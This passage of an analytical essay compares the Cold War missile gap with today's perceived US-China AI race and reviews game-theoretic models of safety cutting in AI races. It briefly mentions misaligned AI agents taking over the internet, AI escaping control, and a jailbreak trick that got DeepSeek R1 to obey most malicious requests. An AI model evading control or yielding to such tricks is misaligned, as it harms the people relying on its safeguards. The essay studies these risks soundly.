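How much the false gap added to the arms race is disputed. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that it set patterns that outlasted the Cold War. One piece of evidence for a large effect is that the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for long-range attack at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 of the new American Minuteman ICBMs, according to Gresham, a popular historian. The United States built about a tenth of that number. In 1967 President Johnson, who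 as a senator had grilled Dulles about the gap, told a gathering, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

The timing suggests that the American missile buildup had other causes as well. The United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik, and it went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the September 1961 estimate had shown that the gap did not exist. In October 1963 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have only 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Military budgets and campaign promises probably help to explain why the American programme stayed so large. Another probable reason is that, although the corrected estimate lowered the count of current Soviet launchers, the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as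 practicable.

In a 1968 CIA review, Stoertz concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. He blamed the shock of the Soviet successes and the habit of comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. He had worked on the estimates himself, and the review was meant to help the CIA's director answer questions from a new administration, but his criticism of the comparison is fair. Comparing a generous forecast for one side with a firm schedule for the other will tend to produce a gap even if the two sides are equal.

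Publicly correcting the mistake may also have done harm by helping to bring about the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The September 1961 estimate had put the number of Soviet launchers for such missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. The same missiles could reach American cities from Cuba. Some historians think Khrushchev was trying to make up for the shortage of ICBMs that Gilpatric had exposed, while others put more weight on his wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

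## Do AI developers misjudge rivals for the same reasons?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) warned that people who work on AI could come to believe in an "AGI gap" as unreal as the missile gap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person.

Belfield starts with the American efforts to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the ICBM in the 1950s. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy for a decisive weapon, but the enemy was not racing. Hitler decided against a large atomic programme in June 1942, and Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs. The American efforts therefore mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, by perhaps a decade for the atomic bomb and about five years for the ICBM.

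Belfield then compares RAND in the late 1950s with the people who work on AI today, and finds a strong sense of urgency and mission in both groups. Daniel Ellsberg and a young colleague at RAND did not join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. AI experts might similarly conclude one day that a rival, most likely China, had more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. They would call for a "sprint" on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $84 billion when Belfield wrote. If the rival was not sprinting, this would mainly make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

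Some of these steps are weaker than others. The United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik and kept building them after it had corrected its estimates, so the missile gap may not have brought them forward by anywhere near five years. A 10% threshold is also low. Someone who sprints because a rival has a 10% chance of winning will usually learn later that the rival was not going to win, but that alone would not make the sprint a mistake, just as insuring a house is not a mistake because it never catches fire.

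The spending has also come about differently than Belfield imagined. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, nearly eight times Belfield's figure. Much of it pays for serving customers, and commercial rivalry among American companies probably explains more of it than fear of China does.

Readers also objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported the argument and only briefly mentioned others that did not. Belfield agreed that they could not show which kind of error is more common, and described the post as a cautionary tale.

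### The bombs and Team B

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, and Belfield accepts that the scientists on the American side were "arguably right" to start. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and President Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, eight months before Hitler decided against a German one. Germany's physicists and its head of arms production, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans' main mistake was to keep relying on an estimate after it had gone out of date.

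American experts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Some thought the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb. In July 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Belfield attributes their speed to extensive spying on the Manhattan Project.

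Khrushchev's boasts had fooled the Americans, but Soviet leaders later made the opposite mistake and disbelieved a true American statement. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, the Soviet Union still assumed the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

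The missile gap may have led to an error in the other direction. American estimates in the mid-1960s underestimated the missile force that the Soviet Union would build by the end of the decade. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment. Two years later the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, study its secret evidence. The panel concluded that the agency had consistently underestimated Soviet power and misread Soviet aims.

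Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cold War, reviewed the declassified record and found that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always made the threat look larger. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led the panel, maintained that it had been right that Soviet strategy aimed at winning a nuclear war, and some later writers agree with him. Richard Betts, a political scientist, thinks the two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a country can plan to win a war that it is trying hard to avoid.

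Wohlstetter therefore had a fair complaint about some past estimates, but the panel formed to correct them overestimated the Soviet threat. According to Paul Warnke, an arms control official, all its members had made careers of viewing that threat with alarm.

### Secrecy and bluff

American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles partly because they could not see most of the places where launch sites might be. AI developers also hide their best work, but outsiders can study a great deal, including released models, data centres and, for many Chinese companies, the models' parameters. However, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private.

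Belfield is more concerned about secrecy on the estimators' own side. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned in autumn 1944 that there was no German programme to deter and resigned. Officials threatened him with deportation if he told colleagues why. But as one reader pointed out, other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed. By then they were deeply committed to the work, and secrecy was only part of the reason the project continued.

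Americans also neglect some of the public evidence about China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes well-informed people in the AI industry who say they are not China experts and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. More satellites would not fix this neglect, because the Chinese government publishes its main AI plans.

The analogy is weak on bluffing. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, while leading Chinese researchers have publicly played down their progress, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also played down his company's progress in a private talk to investors that leaked in July 2026. iFeng Tech's *Record of Liang Wenfeng's Financing Meeting* (2026) reports that he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of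 the compute. US government testers had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 model was only about eight months behind.

Founders usually tell investors how well they are doing, so Liang's modesty is fairly good evidence that he was sincere. However, he was raising money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage of compute. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, according to Fortune (2026). But Li and Wen (2026) report in *What did Liang Wenfeng discuss at his closed-door meeting?*, published in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it.

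### Planning for the worst

In the 1950s, intelligence officers leaned towards worst-case estimates because an underestimate could mean defeat. American officials now reason about AI in a similar way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

This can be a sensible way to decide. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is really sprinting, *L* the harm if it wins unopposed, and *C* the harm done by one's own sprint. If sprinting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

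*p* × *L* > *C*

If there is a 10% chance that the rival is sprinting, sprinting is justified only if losing would be more than ten times as bad as the harm from sprinting. One of Belfield's critics made roughly this point, arguing that people facing an uncertain threat should weigh the possible outcomes instead of defaulting to scepticism. A German monopoly on the atomic bomb would easily have passed that threshold.

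With AI, the sprint itself could be catastrophic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet. Developers therefore have to weigh the worst case about China against the worst case about their own models.

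Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but then assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that, even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. But Bauschard is right that Amodei asserts the claim about military dominance more than he demonstrates it. Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones.

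### Estimators with something to gain

The Air Force's high estimates helped to justify its budget, and AI companies have sometimes used claims about China in a similar way. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. The New Yorker first reported the claim, which one official concluded was "just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it was a national plan to lead an industry, not a secret crash programme. When Elon Musk privately warned in January 2018 that OpenAI faced "certain failure", he named Google as the rival.

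Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more dangerous or more advanced than the evidence supports. Companies have used the threat from China for many purposes. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it made.

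But these companies want different policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A company can also gain from making China look less threatening. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has a stake in the debate too, as the article discloses, because it funded some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

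An estimator's interests are a reason to check an estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong. In the 1950s the Army and Navy also stood to gain from their low estimates, which were much closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

### Anthropic's case and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, makes the fullest case by any frontier developer for staying ahead of China. It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. In a second scenario, the United States does not act and Chinese developers stay close.

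Anthropic does not repeat the central mistake of the missile gap. It estimates that American models are "at least several months ahead", which agrees with independent tests, and adds that such estimates are uncertain. It also thinks the United States has far more compute than China. According to one forecast it cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

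The paper's warnings are mostly about what could happen next, and they are less careful. Its introduction warns of Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". Yet in the scenario it calls "neck-and-neck", Chinese models are still a few months behind in 2028, roughly where they are now. The paper's preferred outcome, a 24-month American lead, is a much larger gap. If time horizons kept growing at their current pace, that lead would let American models handle tasks about 100 times as long as Chinese models could.

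Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the paper rests on seven unfounded assumptions. One is that everything will be decided within two years. Ding joked that AGI is always two years away, and noted that in January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

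Ding's joke is out of date, because six months after he wrote it an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His related point about how slowly technology spreads has held up better. Anthropic claimed that an army could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. Ding's research on more than ten technologies, including electricity, found that countries took decades to adopt them widely, and that electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. Someone who assumes instant adoption will overestimate the danger of a rival's model even if they know exactly how good it is.

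Anthropic's paper claims that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to its hacking abilities. Ding sees some truth in this because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws, though ambiguous, might require a company to tell the government. He doubts Anthropic's claim that close competition discourages safety work, but calls for more research on it.

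Some of the paper's factual claims have since gained support from the American agencies' accusations of distillation in September and from signs that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips for its latest models. Evidence also supports Anthropic's worry about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of the previous year. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

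Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls, since they would hold back competitors that offer similar models at much lower prices. But it also gives up business for its position. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei says that Anthropic is the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, so its policy on China probably reflects conviction as well as self-interest. Ding's criticism of the paper's confidence is fair, since the paper presents only two futures and does not discuss how chip controls might make cooperation on safety harder.

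### Is China racing to AGI?

In 1961 American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred missiles, because the Soviet Union could build them and would have had good reasons to. Many Americans now assume that China is racing to AGI, because it has capable developers and because they think anyone in its position would do the same.

The Chinese government's plans give only weak support for the view that it is racing to build AGI. Its most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ programme, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The programme aims to spread AI through industry, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The latest Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, but its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths". The government has not gathered the country's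 compute into one project. It even requires companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin). That would be a strange policy for a government racing to build AGI, but it could make sense for one that wants its own chip industry first.

The evidence about companies suggests the opposite. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and skips video generation, for example, because it does little for general intelligence. He plans for models that keep learning to eventually build their own successors. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted by Thompson, notes that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to train itself entirely. Chinese developers also have more money than before. DeepSeek raised $7 billion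 in its first funding round, which closed in June.

Liang may not be representative of China, though. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls him unusual among the country's technology leaders, and Brookings names only him and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI. Wanting AGI also doesn't show that a developer is close to building it. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, current assessments do not put China near the point where AI does most of the work of building better AI.

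The government's thinking may be changing too. On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it is not evidence of a race, but it means one can no longer assume the Party ignores the possibility of very powerful AI.

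The claim that China is not racing to AGI was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a race "powerful, yet misleading". Nobody has shown that the Chinese government has made AGI its goal, but some Chinese companies are now clearly pursuing it, with much less compute than their American rivals. American talk of a race may have helped cause this change. Arbel and Tokson warn that each side's investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts more investment, a pattern that political scientists call the security dilemma. If so, an overestimate of a rival's intentions could come true because people acted on it.

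Published plans do not prove intentions. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty on biological weapons and then broke it. But someone who claims that China is secretly racing to develop advanced AI needs evidence, such as researchers who stop publishing or large amounts of compute that disappear from view. Belfield suggests tracking both.

### Blind spots

Psychology helps explain why even honest people misjudge rivals. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. This can be rational, because nobody can interpret evidence without some prior belief, but it makes mistakes last. The missile analysts did this when they took continued tests of the first Soviet ICBM as a sign that wide deployment was near.

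Jervis also argued that people see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in the United States and China, thinks Washington makes this mistake about Chinese AI. Chinese developers compete fiercely with each other, and by Graylin's account neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. The Chinese state can still direct these companies when it chooses, as Graylin acknowledges, and it has pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

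People also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, says that Americans have plenty of chips and imagine AGI coming from software that improves itself. Chinese researchers have fewer chips and a strong robotics industry, and more often imagine it coming from machines that learn from the physical world. Qian concludes that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

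These explanations are mostly about countries, but in 1991 the management researchers Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman argued that companies often fail to think through their competitors' decisions. They used this to explain why industries build too many factories and why companies overpay when they buy one another.

An experiment by Bazerman and the economist William Samuelson illustrates the blind spot. Participants bid for a company that is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. Only the owner knows the true value, and the owner accepts any bid that at least matches it. Most people bid between $50 and $75. If the owner accepts a bid of $60, the company must be worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average. That makes it worth an average of $45 to the bidder, who loses $15 a share on average. The same reasoning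 applies to any bid, so the best choice is not to bid. People lose money because they don't consider what they could infer from the owner's acceptance.

A developer that takes a rival's released model as the rival's best makes a similar mistake, because it doesn't ask why the rival was willing to release that model. One common reason is that the rival already has something better, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra. This mistake leads developers to underestimate rivals, while the tendencies Jervis described can make a rival look more threatening than it is. Together, these two explanations fit the mixed record of errors in AI better than the missile gap does, since nearly all the errors in that episode were overestimates.

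### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers sell each other access to their models, so a developer can learn within weeks that a rival's new product is weaker than expected. SpaceXAI even rents a data centre to Anthropic. The US Air Force could not buy a Soviet ICBM to test, and American analysts needed years to find out that the Soviet Union had almost none. AI developers' internal models and future plans remain much harder for rivals to judge than their products.

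The competition in AI is also closer than the missile race was in 1961, when the United States had at least ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. The two leading American AI companies are close together, and most estimates put Chinese developers between two or three months (Graylin's figure) and eight months behind them. Someone who believes a strong rival is close behind is therefore right that the rival exists, though they may have the number of months wrong.

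Knowledge also spreads much faster in AI. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but its release showed that reasoning models were possible, and DeepSeek had one four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that moves faster can therefore speed up its competitors too. They accept that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. An overestimate of an AI rival can therefore become accurate within months. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had four ICBM launchers and still had only four a year later.

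Arbel and Tokson object more broadly that AI is not a race at all, because it has no finish line. Anthropic's paper agrees that the word "race" falsely suggests one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that nobody came to rule the world by winning an electricity race, and that a country two years behind in AI still has AI, only slightly worse. The essay allows one exception, in which AI improves itself so quickly that whoever starts first leaves everyone else behind, but it argues that the winner would probably lose control of the AI anyway.

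The exception looks more likely than it did when GPT-4 was the latest model. Amodei writes that since roughly the summer of 2026 AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it helps to build its successors. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit such gains, which would let others catch up. If they are right, being a few months behind matters much less than talk of a race implies.

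The missile analysts had worked out roughly how many launchers would threaten American cities and bomber bases, so satellite photographs could eventually prove them wrong. Nobody has given a comparable figure for AI. Bauschard asks which abilities a dangerous Chinese lead would involve, how large it would have to be and how long it would need to last. Without answers, people can keep warning of a gap regardless of test results.

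Belfield's analogy therefore works best for American claims about what China's government intends. People who make these claims often stand to gain from them, rely on assumptions about a rival they have not studied closely, and say little that could be proven wrong. The analogy works poorly for how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate one another's progress, because these companies really are competing, can try each other's products, and have underestimated their rivals about as often as they have overestimated them.

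## Does misjudging a rival lead to riskier choices?

Developers have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, but these errors do harm only if someone acts on them. No public record seems to link a company's estimate of a rival to the safety tests it then ran or skipped. The evidence comes instead from mathematical models of technology races and one experiment in which people played competing companies.

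### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

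A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows both capabilities. Let *D* be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

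(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *D*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader would lose the race if it were more careful than this, and it gains nothing by being less careful. So it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1

which is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same expected payoff, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

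Now suppose the leader overestimates the follower and believes its lead is only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, although the follower is no stronger than before.

Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse mistaken beliefs. Putting one into their formula is an extra step that assumes the mistaken team acts as if its belief were true and the other team does not notice the mistake. The same step works for the other possible errors and requires the follower's usual safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives this as 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example, that is 0.3, which leaves the follower just short of winning.

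| Who is wrong (true lead 0.3, enmity 0.5) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.3 | Leader | 40% |
| Leader overestimates follower (believes lead is 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | Leader | 80% |
| Leader underestimates follower (believes lead is 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.3 | Follower | 70% |
| Follower overestimates leader (believes lead is 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | Leader | 40% |
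| Follower underestimates leader (believes lead is 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | Follower | 90% |

Three of the four errors make a disaster more likely, and the worst is a follower's belief that it has almost caught up. Underestimating the follower is also dangerous, because the leader takes every precaution, loses as a result, and leaves a less careful team to build the AI. If the follower noticed how careful the leader was being, it could win with a safety level just below 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be only about 30%.

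Misjudging a rival can also make the race safer. If two teams are tied and know it, the formula gives a safety level of zero, because either could win by being slightly less careful than the other. Now suppose each believes it leads by 0.2, as two companies might if each compared its own internal model with the other's released one. Each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 100% to 60%. Even if each wrongly believes it is behind by 0.2, both choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

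### When more knowledge raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found a more general version of this effect, which they call "the curse of too much information". They compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. Each capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

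For two teams, the paper's formulas for the average chance of disaster simplify to

private knowledge: (1 + *e*)² / 3μ², if μ is at least 1 + *e*

public knowledge: *e*/μ − *e*²/3μ², if μ is at least *e*

For smaller values of μ, the private formula is 1 − 2μ/(3 + 3*e*). Some results are:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
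| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. With public knowledge, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if capability matters less and the teams don't much mind losing, as in the last row.

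With public knowledge, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 45%, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are five teams than when there are only two.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that is unrealistic, because research involves luck, and replace it with a probability. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side wins with probability

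1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × (*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The constant e is about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A side ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled states competing for a dangerous military technology, and they intend the model to cover advanced AI. In their model, revealing capabilities makes two states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply to win if they discover that they are close. In their main example, the second effect is stronger when *m* is above 6, so public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge, while below 6 it is safer.

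It is hard to say whether decisiveness in AI is high or low. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when researchers can predict how effort turns into progress, and AI has improved at a fairly steady exponential rate. But the top place in AI rankings has changed within weeks, so small leads have not decided much so far.

They illustrate the model with historical races. In their account of the missile gap, the United States took a risky course because Soviet secrecy led it to believe it was far behind. This example is weaker than it looks, since the American buildup also had other causes. The race for the first satellite is a better example. The United States underestimated Soviet progress and was in no hurry until Sputnik's launch revealed its mistake. It then rushed, failing in its first attempt in December 1957 and launching a satellite in January 1958.

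None of these comparisons tests error in the ordinary sense, because players in both models know the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is, even though they may be uncertain about a rival. The American agencies that forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles were wrong about the range of possibilities.

### Secret progress and a pact to go slowly

The pacing that Amodei has called for could work without a law, but only if each company trusts that it would soon notice the others speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh calculate how soon it would need to notice.

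Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the best AI goes beyond what safety research can handle, and its probability per unit of time is then the hazard, λ. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

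Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, exactly in step with safety research. The total value of doing this forever, as a multiple of a firm's current profits, is

*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

A firm can instead race in secret. Its rival keeps pacing until the new capability becomes visible after a monitoring lag, *L*, and then races as well. By that time the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*, which it never loses. If the hazard is constant, the value of cheating works out as

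*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*)) / *k* + e^(−*kL*) / (*r* − α + β + λ)

with *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ. The first part is the profit earned before the rival notices, and the second is the profit after that. Pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*.

Take *g* = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.5 and *r* = 1. Pacing is then worth 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. With a hazard of 0.4, *k* is 0.65 and cheating is worth

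1.538 − 0.427 × e^(−0.65*L*)

This equals 1.33 when *L* is about 1.13, so the firms can sustain pacing if each sees the other's progress within 1.13 units of time. With a hazard of 0.3, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.29.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None, even if firms see each other's progress at once |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 1.96 |
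| 0.5 or more | Any lag |

A pact between firms can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats also puts its own future profits at risk. Secrecy that two firms could tolerate at a hazard of 0.4 would break their pact at 0.3, and nobody knows the real hazard nearly that precisely.

In one unit of time in the example, a racing firm's own progress multiplies its profits by about 2.7, and a discount rate of 1 makes profits one unit away worth only 37% as much as profits now. These units are not months, so the example can't show whether the weeks or months that companies now keep models in-house are too long.

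A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. With a hazard of 0.4 and no lag, each firm gets 1.33 if both pace and 1.11 if both race. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best by racing too. So two firms can end up with the worse result purely because each misjudges what the other would be willing to do.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that what a firm sees, however late, is accurate. The agreement they describe for intermediate hazards relies on the threat of racing. Each firm paces only while everything it has seen is consistent with the other pacing, and otherwise races from then on. If a firm misread a rival's benchmark score or believed a false rumour, it would start racing against a company that had kept to the agreement, and that company would then race too. Real companies would have to allow for such mistakes, perhaps by investigating before they responded.

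### Waiting for the other to stop

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which each firm can only advance at full speed or stop for good. Each step increases the danger, and when one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

If the delay is zero, the firms eventually stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that they go no further than a firm would if it always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that has stopped. So underestimating how long a rival will continue can also encourage risk.

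If news that a rival has stopped takes long to arrive, there may be an outcome in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage, since the rival keeps advancing until it hears the news. In one example, with time measured in years, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profits, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. Yet if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, racing forever is still each firm's best response to the other's racing. When the average delay is shorter than that, both firms always stop eventually, but they go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. This overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

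Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, neither firm ever stops, even if both would have been willing to. This is the closest these models come to the fear that a rival such as China would never slow down. If that fear is wrong, it could cause a disastrous race between two sides that would both prefer to stop.

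In this version, faster news can make things worse. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still stop together at the start, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, so neither does. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below 0.6. The harmful middle range disappears if each firm puts the chance above about 12%. If each puts it below about 5%, no speed of detection helps. These percentages are low because disaster is extremely likely in the example, and a less dangerous technology would require more trust.

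### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited through the research website Prolific, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338, whose average age was about 28. Almost half were South African.

Each participant played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

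The danger fell only on the winner. Before paying out, the computer calculated the winner's chance of a setback, in which the winner would lose all the points from the race:

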